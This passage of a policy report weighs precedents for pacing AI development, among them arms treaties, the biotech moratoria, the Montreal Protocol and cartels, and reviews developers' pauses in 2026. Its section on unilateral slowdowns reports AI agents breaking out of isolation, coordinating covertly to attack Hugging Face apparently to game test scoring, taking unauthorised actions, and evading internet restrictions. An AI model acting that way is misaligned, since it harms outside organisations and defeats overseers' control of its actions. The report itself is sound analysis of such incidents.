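However, SALT I counted launchers, not warheads. Both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile, and a country that replaced 500 single-warhead missiles with 500 three-warhead missiles gained 1,000 warheads without adding a launcher. Each superpower added thousands of warheads over the following decade. A satellite cannot see how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so when later treaties limited warheads, the parties needed inspectors.

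The United States and the Soviet Union learned to design inspections that revealed little. In talks on medium-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The 1987 treaty banned these missiles and relied on narrower checks. At one Soviet factory that also made permitted missiles, American inspectors used a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Researchers now propose similar private checks for AI chips. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States left it and accused Russia of cheating.

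The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement of their weapons over the lifetime of New START, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2023 Russia formally refused inspections and halted the data exchanges, though Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) notes that both sides said they still observed the numerical limits. The limits therefore seem to have outlasted the inspections by several years, but during that time each side was relying partly on the other's word.

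The New START treaty between Russia and the United States expired on 5 February 2026. It had become hard to renew because China's arsenal was catching up with theirs. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the treaty's main limits for another year, but Donald Trump gave no formal reply. Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China refused because it had an estimated 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States had around 4,000 each, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*.

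When New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Six months later, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps towards limits. One possible change is that Xi's published remarks did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two must make deep cuts before it will negotiate (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

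### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had hoped to ban underground tests too, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle doubtful cases, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three, so the negotiators left underground tests out. Each side could detect the other kinds of test from outside its rival's borders, using aircraft that collected radioactive dust and instruments that picked up distant blasts.

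The treaty has no end date, and none of the three original parties has tested a weapon above ground since. A few underground tests broke the rules by leaking radioactive material across borders, but the governments only complained. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty survived their tests, probably because both countries were too far behind to threaten the superpowers' position.

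The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty succeeded in limiting fallout but did much less to limit the arms race, because both superpowers carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. A limit on releasing AI models could likewise do little to slow development if developers kept improving the models internally.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 completely banned developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate to check compliance. The Soviet Union signed and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at supposedly civilian research institutes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the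 programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

The convention is still in force and has 189 parties, none of which has used its right to withdraw, as Finke notes. It would rank among the most successful treaties if success were measured by how long they last, even though one of its leading members broke it for about two decades.

The naval treaty, SALT I and the test ban had no inspectors either, so the lack of them does not fully explain the failure. Foreign governments could see battleships, silos and atmospheric explosions for themselves, but a laboratory growing anthrax looks much like one making vaccines, and its staff can hide the anthrax in a few freezers.

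A total ban also leaves less room for error. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating changes the balance of power more when the other side has none. Fifty hidden warheads would have added about 3% to a New START arsenal of 1,550, but they would be decisive against a disarmed rival. This is a point in favour of limits that leave each side with some capability, provided that a small violation brings only a small advantage.

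### How AI compares

The arms limits that lasted covered objects that governments could count. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the number of advanced chips or a pause in building data centres. But data centres pose a problem similar to the one that negotiators between the wars failed to solve for aircraft factories, because counting the chips will not show what they are being used for. A cap on chips would also allow software to keep improving, much as the naval treaty allowed navies to keep building cruisers.

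Rough parity is harder to judge. Finke estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI. Under an agreement that froze this lead, China would have to accept an inferior position, as Japan did in 1922 before rejecting it in 1934. China might accept equal limits more readily, but in Gan's model of a pause, a follower that resembles the leader can catch up sooner after a breakout. Nuclear rivals could accept parity because extra warheads add little once each side can destroy the other. In AI, a small lead might grow into a large one through recursive self-improvement, so equal rivals could have more reason to fear a secret sprint.

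The small number of parties needed is more encouraging. An agreement between the United States and China would cover almost all frontier AI developers, and the test ban shows that members can tolerate outsiders who are far behind. But this advantage may not last. Washington lost interest in a two-country nuclear treaty when China's arsenal began to grow, and as AI technology spreads, other countries could get close to the frontier in far less time than China has taken to build its warheads.

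AI compares worst with past arms limits on the speed of technical change. The naval powers expected a battleship to serve for 20 years, but the aircraft carrier overtook it while the limits were in force. If the computing power needed for a given AI capability kept halving every eight months, it would fall by a factor of nearly six million over the 15 years that New START lasted. That rate is unlikely to continue for so long, but few AI caps could go even three years without revision. The parties would have to renegotiate repeatedly, and each time a dissatisfied government would have a chance to leave.

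States in an AI agreement would also have less time to respond to cheating. A country that saw a rival building a new battleship had several years to build its own. A frontier data centre can take as little as four months to build, and a state that secretly used its existing chips for forbidden training would not have to build anything. Two years' notice of withdrawal, as under the naval treaty, would be very valuable in an AI agreement, but a government that expected to win in less than two years would have little reason to give it.

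### Did the treaties cause the restraint?

Governments tend to sign treaties they expect to keep. Because of this selection, a treaty may have a good record of compliance only because it required very little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare the problem to judging school orchestras by their mistakes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

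Downs and colleagues argue that a treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done, is a better measure than compliance. Deeper treaties bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows even faster. They were responding to scholars who concluded that enforcement matters little because states usually comply with treaties even when nobody punishes violations.

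Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each charge 100% tariffs and would both gain from cutting them. If the countries agree to cut tariffs by 5%, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to deter cheating. Even a threat to retaliate forever can sustain a cut of at most about 37%. These numbers depend on the payoffs they chose, but the same reasoning suggests that weak enforcement could sustain a slight slowdown in AI development and might not sustain one large enough to make a real difference to safety.

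The Biological Weapons Convention is an example of a shallow treaty, one that changes little about what its members do. The United States had already given up biological weapons in 1969, three years before it signed, so it had to change almost nothing to comply. The Soviet Union wanted biological weapons, and the convention did not stop it from pursuing them. The test ban also put few limits on the superpowers' weapons designers, who could continue their work underground.

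The naval treaty required deeper cuts. The United States scrapped several capital ships it was already building, including a battleship about three-quarters complete. But taxpayers were tired of military spending after the war, and Congress might have cancelled some of the ships anyway. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the naval treaties did hold back spending on large warships for over a decade, while the same governments kept competing in weapons they had not limited. This contrast is useful evidence that the limits had an effect, but it is not conclusive, because the governments had chosen to limit the weapon that was easiest to watch.

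Researchers have tried to separate the two effects statistically, though for a financial rule rather than for weapons. Members of the International Monetary Fund can accept an obligation not to restrict payments for foreign trade. The political scientist Beth Simmons had estimated that accepting it made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, adjusted for the kind of country that signed and reduced the estimate to 13 points. In a reply, Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, argued that most of the difference came from other changes in the statistics. When they corrected only for the kind of country that signed, the estimate fell from about 16 points to 13. Simmons was defending her own earlier work, but even 13 points is a substantial effect. She also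 argued that a treaty can have both effects, by attracting governments that mean to comply and then giving them a reputation to lose if they stop.

Governments may also sign arms agreements for reasons that have little to do with restraint. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that American policymakers have pursued advantage over their rivals as well as stability and disarmament, sometimes in the same treaty. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Such motives can make an agreement more stable, because its members gain something beyond safety. An AI agreement that protected the American and Chinese lead over everyone else might last for this reason, but other countries could reasonably call it a cartel.

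The end of New START will help test whether the treaty was restraining the United States and Russia. Experts told Reuters that each country could deploy hundreds more warheads within a couple of years. If both do, the treaty's ceiling was probably holding them back. If neither does, cost or a lack of interest may have been much of the reason they stayed under the ceiling, although each could also be holding back now to avoid provoking the other.

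An AI agreement would be easier to judge if developers recorded their plans before signing it. If a developer already planned to double its training compute in the next year and the agreement allowed a tripling, the developer would comply without changing its plans. If it instead had to cancel a training run it had already paid for, as the United States scrapped its unfinished battleships, its compliance would be much better evidence of restraint.

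## What do past slowdowns in science and industry show?

Molecular biologists paused a promising line of research in 1974, then resumed it under rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments, which makes theirs the closest precedent for pacing AI. But they had little money at stake. In cases where there was more to gain from going ahead, restraint lasted mainly when participants gained more by joining an agreement than by staying out, or when outsiders could not easily take the participants' place.

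### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that they could join DNA from different organisms and copy the result, called recombinant DNA, inside bacteria. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. Paul Berg of Stanford University had already postponed one of his experiments for this reason.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the second would give them DNA from animal viruses. Cohen and Boyer, the people best placed to exploit the method, also signed. Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National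 Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this means only that no breach came to light.

Scientists do not always comply when colleagues ask for restraint. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, a few physicists asked their colleagues in 1939 to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway.

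In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, but kept a few experiments off limits, such as cloning DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American academic biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite. They also set three levels of biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. At the middle level, no more than one cell in 100 million could survive. Researchers could partly make up for a less secure room by using a weaker bacterium.

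The NIH loosened the rules as evidence came in. In one test, researchers put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Revisions from 1979 onwards exempted many experiments, and by the early 1980s most of the research needed only modest precautions.

Industry did not yet have much influence when the slowdown in recombinant DNA research began. The conference's *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) noted that the new techniques had no practical applications yet but predicted many. Boyer co-founded the first big biotechnology company, Genentech, in April 1976, and its first outside investor put in $100,000. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money. Companies generally said they would follow the guidelines, but Congress never passed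 a law requiring them to.

The limits on recombinant DNA research came under strain once a product was in sight. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, that was racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The researchers said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Genentech used a synthetic gene, which the guidelines treated more leniently than natural human DNA. A Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to get the containment it needed. None of this turned out to be dangerous, but it suggests how a much larger prize might have tested the 1974 moratorium.

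AI shares some of the conditions that made the biologists' pause work. A few laboratories lead the field, many of their scientists are worried, and the capability thresholds in Amodei's plan resemble the biologists' graded rules. But a biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained mainly scientific credit, and would have had to publish the forbidden experiment to claim it. An AI developer can use a forbidden advance to improve its products without telling anyone how it did so.

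The biologists were also fortunate that their tests showed less danger than they had feared, so the rules mostly became looser over time. AI developers would have to keep to their rules even if tests showed that the danger was growing.

### Stopping the money, and punishing the first breach

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, sometimes to learn how a pandemic might start. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. It asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted 10 of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

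The government could easily enforce this pause because it was funding the research. It lacks that leverage over frontier AI companies, which fund their own. Exceptions to the pause also depended on how officials classified the work. Some of the halted research could help scientists prepare vaccines and drugs, much as some AI capability research also helps safety, so officials had to decide case by case which purpose mattered more. They did this for 21 projects with little commercial value, whereas an AI regulator would have to sort thousands of experiments a month while companies contested its decisions.

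Restraint on heritable human genome editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants can inherit, depended on professional norms and a patchwork of national laws. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to produce a child until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed to its use. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans but did not stop him.

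He apparently expected acclaim, but scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. Apart from a third child from He's project, no further births from edited embryos have been confirmed, so the norm seems to have survived, and the punishment may have strengthened it.

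The norm against editing human embryos for pregnancy could survive He Jiankui's breach because it gave him no advantage that others needed to match. Producing one edited child does not make the next easier to produce, and hardly anyone wanted to pay for the procedure. If an AI developer broke an agreement and built a much better model, customers might want it, and it could be used to help build its successor. Punishing the developer afterwards would not remove its lead.

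### How the Montreal Protocol made joining pay

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Every country gains from a healthy ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs, so each has a reason to let others give them up instead, and no world government can force them to cooperate.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) modelled treaties that no third party can enforce and found that they often achieve little. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a successful climate treaty must require substantial cuts in emissions while also getting countries to join and comply. A treaty can easily meet some of these conditions without meeting them all. Nearly every country joined the 1992 climate convention, and all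 that joined complied, because it did not oblige them to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did require some cuts, but the United States stayed out, and by 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target.

The Montreal Protocol changed what countries stood to gain. Members could not trade CFCs, or some products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 4 more than it gains from its own cuts, and that its trade in the affected goods is worth 10. (These numbers are invented.) If a share *k* of its trading partners has joined, then:

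- joining costs 4 + 10(1 − *k*), because it loses its trade with non-members;
- staying out costs 10*k*, because it loses its trade with members.

Joining costs a country less than staying out only if *k* exceeds 70%. The trade ban has therefore turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) similarly finds that linking trade to a global public good creates a coordination game at best. If substitutes and outside money cut the cost of giving up CFCs from 4 to 1, the threshold falls to 55%.

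The treaty's designers also reduced the risk of joining early. The treaty took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. In 1990 the members created a fund to help poorer countries switch away from CFCs, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. India had been planning to expand its CFC production. It joined in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and payments became available, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

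Substitutes made the chemical industry less hostile to cuts in CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and could hope to sell the replacements. Officials in the United States, the leading country, also estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFC use would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of well over $1 trillion, even if no other country followed.

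Because the benefits were so large, some economists have asked whether governments would have made the same cuts without the treaty. In *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, Swanson and Mason (2002) compared estimated emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect. Still, the United States had much less reason to cheat than it would in an AI race.

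Parties to an AI agreement could copy the trade measures. Few companies make advanced chips, so members could deny the chips to outsiders, and they could offer poorer countries access to models, as Plan A proposes. Denying chips is a weaker threat against China because the United States already restricts sales of its best chips there. Those restrictions would give China a reason to join only if the United States offered to lift them.

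The lack of an adequate substitute is a bigger difficulty. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, but a government that wants a more capable AI system than its rival's will not be satisfied with a safer but less capable one. Frontier models are also nearly the whole business for OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than 2% of it.

Cheating on the CFC ban also did harm only slowly. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. The ozone layer could withstand a delay of several years in responding, whereas in Gan's model of an AI pause the leader has at most 12 months to respond to a breakout.

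### Rivals who agree to produce less

In a production cartel, rival companies agree to sell less so that prices rise. Most countries now forbid this, but cartels are useful evidence because they have often tried to keep competitors to a slower pace. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews dozens of studies of private cartels and finds that they lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and some lasted for decades.

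Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and nearly 80% ended because the authorities intervened. Some of these may already have been failing, because members often reported a cartel once it had stopped being profitable. The French company Rhône-Poulenc gave evidence about its cartel in methionine, an animal feed additive, after Monsanto had refused to join and had undermined the price, but it kept quiet about another cartel whose two members controlled the whole world market.

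All these figures need some caution. Prosecutors see only the cartels they catch, and very short-lived ones may leave no trace. A cartel may also keep meeting long after it has stopped affecting prices.

Economists have traditionally expected secret cheating to be the main cause of failure. The studies in the 2006 survey give a more mixed picture:

| Sample | Ended by cheating or disagreement | Ended by new producers or substitutes |
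|---|---|---|
| 23 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 44% | 26% |
| 29 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 59% | 41% |
| 54 international cartels, 1888–1984 | 33% | 33% |
| 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 24% | 16% |

These samples group cheating with open disputes over how to share the market. Levenstein and Suslow also collected case studies of 19 industries, which treat cheating and these disputes separately. New producers ended just over a third of the cartels in those industries, bargaining problems about a quarter, and cheating fewer than a tenth.

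#### When output is hard to observe

Cheating may end few cartels because members work hard to detect it. A company that can see only its own sales can't tell whether they fell because a rival secretly cut its price or because customers are buying less. For example, if demand drops in 20% of months and a rival independently cheats in 5%, sales fall in 24% of months, and a rival is cheating in only about a fifth of those. A cartel that started a price war after every fall would usually be punishing members who had done nothing wrong, but one that never responded would let members cheat without risk.

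About 80% of the 81 cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Members of one pipe cartel had auditors certify their sales. European cardboard producers sent their figures to Fides, a Swiss company that combined them and returned only the totals. An AI agreement could use a similar intermediary to collect figures on computing power without revealing developers' plans to their rivals. But it would rely on what developers chose to report, and there would be no customers to notice a secret training run.

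About a third of the cartels also agreed in advance what to do about members that sold too much. In the vitamin A cartel, a company well over its quota at the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such schemes were less likely to collapse on their own, while cartels that punished members were more likely to. Punishment may not have caused the collapses, since a cartel already in trouble has more violations to punish. Even so, the finding is evidence against an AI agreement that relies only on the threat to race after a breach.

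Compensating for overuse would be harder in AI. A developer that used too much computing power in one quarter could use less in the next, but it would keep what it had learned.

#### When new producers enter

A cartel that cuts sales by 20% achieves nothing if newcomers supply the missing 20%. The higher price attracts them, and the longer it lasts, the more time they have to build factories. American salt producers tried repeatedly to fix prices in the nineteenth century, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because it was so easy to start making salt. Chinese producers' share of the vitamin B6 market rose from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the established companies gave up their agreement.

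Frontier AI is much harder to enter than salt, because a newcomer needs enormous data centres and scarce expertise. But pacing would give followers more time to catch up, and the methods they need would keep leaking out. High costs at the frontier are also a danger, because a developer that had borrowed heavily to build data centres could be the first to leave a pacing agreement. In the 2010 study, a cartel was more likely to fail by itself if one of its members could not cover its interest payments, because such a company needs money too urgently to wait. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) examined more than 500 American cartels and found that they broke up more often when real interest rates were high, which also points to impatience.

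The number of members had no clear effect on how long the 81 cartels lasted, although in Han and colleagues' model each extra developer makes restraint harder. Many of the larger cartels coordinated through a trade association, and most operated in industries that a few companies dominated. A pacing agreement with ten members might therefore be workable if a capable organisation coordinated it.

Coordinating the pace of AI development is harder than maintaining most cartels, for two reasons. Restraint raised a cartel's profits almost at once, while much of the benefit of pacing AI would come from preventing a disaster. A company that cheated on a cartel also usually kept its extra sales only until its rivals cut their own prices, whereas a developer that cheated on a pacing agreement might gain a lead its rivals could never close.

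Governments could make a pacing agreement last longer by supporting it. In Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey, a sample of 40 legal Japanese export cartels with active state support lasted ten years on average, about twice as long as cartels in general. Other cartels persuaded governments to keep competitors out with tariffs or regulations. A state that licensed frontier developers could similarly keep reckless newcomers from breaking a safe pace, but it would also protect the incumbents' profits.

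## What have developers and governments done so far?

Developers slowed parts of their work several times in 2026, but each company acted alone, usually after its own systems had misbehaved. Governments have agreed to talk about AI, report incidents and test models. As of early December 2026, none of their main agreements limited how fast developers may advance.

### Promises to pause

Anthropic made the first formal promise of this kind in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy required stronger safeguards at each step up in capability, and the company promised not to release a dangerous model until those safeguards were in place. Other leading developers published their own voluntary versions, as Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts.

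The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the systems of 2023, and ASL-3 covered the next level of risk. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that it would know what to look for next. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections, which it added because the model might help a novice make a biological weapon. By then Anthropic had set capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed tests for early warning signs that the 2023 version required. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 version was outdated because a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic had disclosed that change only in a marked-up PDF.

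In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That condition makes some sense in an assurance game, because a developer that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer. But if two developers both follow this rule and neither has a significant lead, neither has to pause, however dangerous their models are.

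The original pledge barely constrained Anthropic in 2023, when no model was near the higher danger levels, and Anthropic weakened it as its models got closer to them. Some advocates of these policies had always thought the promises could be broken, but hoped that legislators could more easily require a practice once most developers followed it voluntarily. That has partly worked, since California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. But Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps a different policy "for real".

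### Slowing down alone

Anthropic and OpenAI took the main steps towards restraint in 2026, and all of them were unilateral.

| Step | What outsiders could see | Cost to the company | Did rivals match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds its Mythos model, February to June | The missing release | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Partly: OpenAI has also given some models to selected partners first |
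| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, August | Only its own announcement | Its largest planned training run waits until 28 August | Anthropic also paused, after incidents of its own |
| Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks, summer | Only its own announcement, made afterwards | About 150 product engineers change jobs and new features wait | It followed OpenAI's disclosure of a similar pause |
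| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September | Its announcement and a cancelled release | "A real competitive cost", by its own account | No rival announced a joint pause |
| Anthropic delays pretraining from November to January | Its share prospectus and Amodei's essay | At least six weeks on one model | OpenAI proposed common standards the same day, but no delay |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Very little | Probably small | OpenAI's statement that day contained no such rule |

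The summer pauses began with an accident in which OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the software platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, so it could not have reported the failure promptly even if an agreement had required it to.

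In late July, Anthropic also reported two incidents, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The company had switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards for testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It then paused some training of unreleased models. Pretraining researchers worked on security, and product teams stopped developing new features.

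Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before it could return to its old work. This is close to the definition of pacing, because resuming development depended on progress on safety. But Anthropic chose the criteria and judged whether its teams had met them. The pause also came about six months after the company dropped its pledge to pause, so its written policy was a poor predictor of its actions.

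These pauses are only weak evidence that developers would keep to a shared pace. A company whose agents have just broken into other organisations' computers has good reasons of its own to stop and fix them, including lawsuits and nervous customers. It would probably do the same even if nobody in the industry were worried about racing. Axios observed in September that neither company was stopping.

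### What the chief executives offered

OpenAI's public position changed over the summer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in June OpenAI argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must decide the rules, a day before Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow down. By 11 September, Altman was telling staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report.

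Amodei published his first essay on pacing the next day, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly endorsed its direction. Mark Zuckerberg instead implied that the industry had no need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had independently delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

Altman's offer depended on what other companies did, and the endorsements set no date or size for a slowdown. Developers can all sincerely prefer a joint slowdown and still wait for somebody else to begin. The part of Amodei's plan that OpenAI copied, embedded evaluators, was the part Anthropic had already promised to carry out alone, and it was a much smaller burden than delaying a model.

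On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days the company announced another pause, covering other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

In its November statement, OpenAI complained that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers worked to comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers that cannot see each other's progress may race, even though they would pace themselves if they could see it. OpenAI paused anyway, which suggests it thought the immediate danger to itself outweighed the drawbacks of pausing. It said it was publishing its perplexity scores, despite their commercial sensitivity, to help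 create a shared measure. Rivals can use those scores to judge how far OpenAI has progressed, but not whether it has paused.

### Anthropic's six weeks

The delay Anthropic announced on 30 November is better evidence of restraint, because no accident forced it. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said the company had no credible concern that a safety or security incident had occurred. Anthropic had raised the standard it wanted to meet before training its next generation of models. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

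Amodei said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, its six-week delay would have used up almost half of that lead. The delay would have used up about 12% to 23% of a six- to 12-month lead over Chinese developers. These are upper estimates, because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay.

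Some of the work also benefits Anthropic directly. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Both measures make it harder to steal model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Theft of a frontier model could endanger everyone, but it would also give a competitor Anthropic's most valuable property. Even a company with no interest in pacing might accept a short delay to prevent such a theft.

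The developer who writes the blog Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can verify the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and the public will not see the day training starts. However, Anthropic had already said in its prospectus of 26 October, which it filed before selling shares to the public, that it was delaying a new model by more than a month. The blogger accepts that the schedule did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's embedded team might be able to confirm the dates, but readers would depend on what METR is free to publish.

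In its prospectus, Anthropic listed the six-week delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. When Amodei's essay brought the delay into the news, the shares rose about 7%. The rise is weak evidence that investors cared little about the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock the same day.

The 14-day rule, which exempts safety work, delays development less and is harder to check. Amodei calls it an experiment. Altman's call for limits, published the same day, concerned a future threshold for every developer, so it did not commit OpenAI to any delay now.

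### New models in the same months

Developers kept releasing frontier models despite the pauses. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first pacing essay. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but restricted access at first. Anthropic followed with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

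A release mostly reflects earlier work, so a model released in September does not prove that its developer was racing that month. Anthropic was also holding back some newer models from general release until it had better filters against misuse, according to Tech Trenches. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it does little to slow research if the company keeps using the model internally.

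Measurements from inside Anthropic are more informative than release dates. In October, METR estimated that over a year that included the summer pause, the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Progress might have been even faster without the pause, but the estimate provides no evidence that restraint had offset the acceleration that worried Amodei.

### What competition law forbids

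Companies have a legal reason to act alone. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal whether or not it did any good. Executives can go to prison for the clearest violations, and customers can sue for three times their losses. An agreement to release fewer models, or delay them, could look a lot like an agreement to limit output.

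Companies cannot rely on safety as a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a rule by a society of professional engineers that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures, but the court said that only Congress could decide whether competition was bad for the public.

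Regulators have also pursued companies for slowing down a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. A court might take seriously that AI developers would be holding back something they consider dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back something that made their products less harmful. It might also examine a shared safety standard more leniently, weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. But a company's lawyers could not be sure of either in advance.

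Competition law still allows developers to pause independently, lobby the government together and obey a common law. They have so far slowed down separately and jointly signed open letters and declarations, which fits these rules. But competition law only partly explains their behaviour, because it did not stop any company from pausing for longer on its own.

Amodei wants antitrust exemptions for some kinds of coordination, and Congress has given limited protection before. Under a 1984 law, companies that register a joint research project can be sued only for the actual damage they cause, instead of three times that amount. The Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. A similar arrangement for AI could protect only those limits that an agency had approved, which would also address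 the fear that companies would form a cartel.

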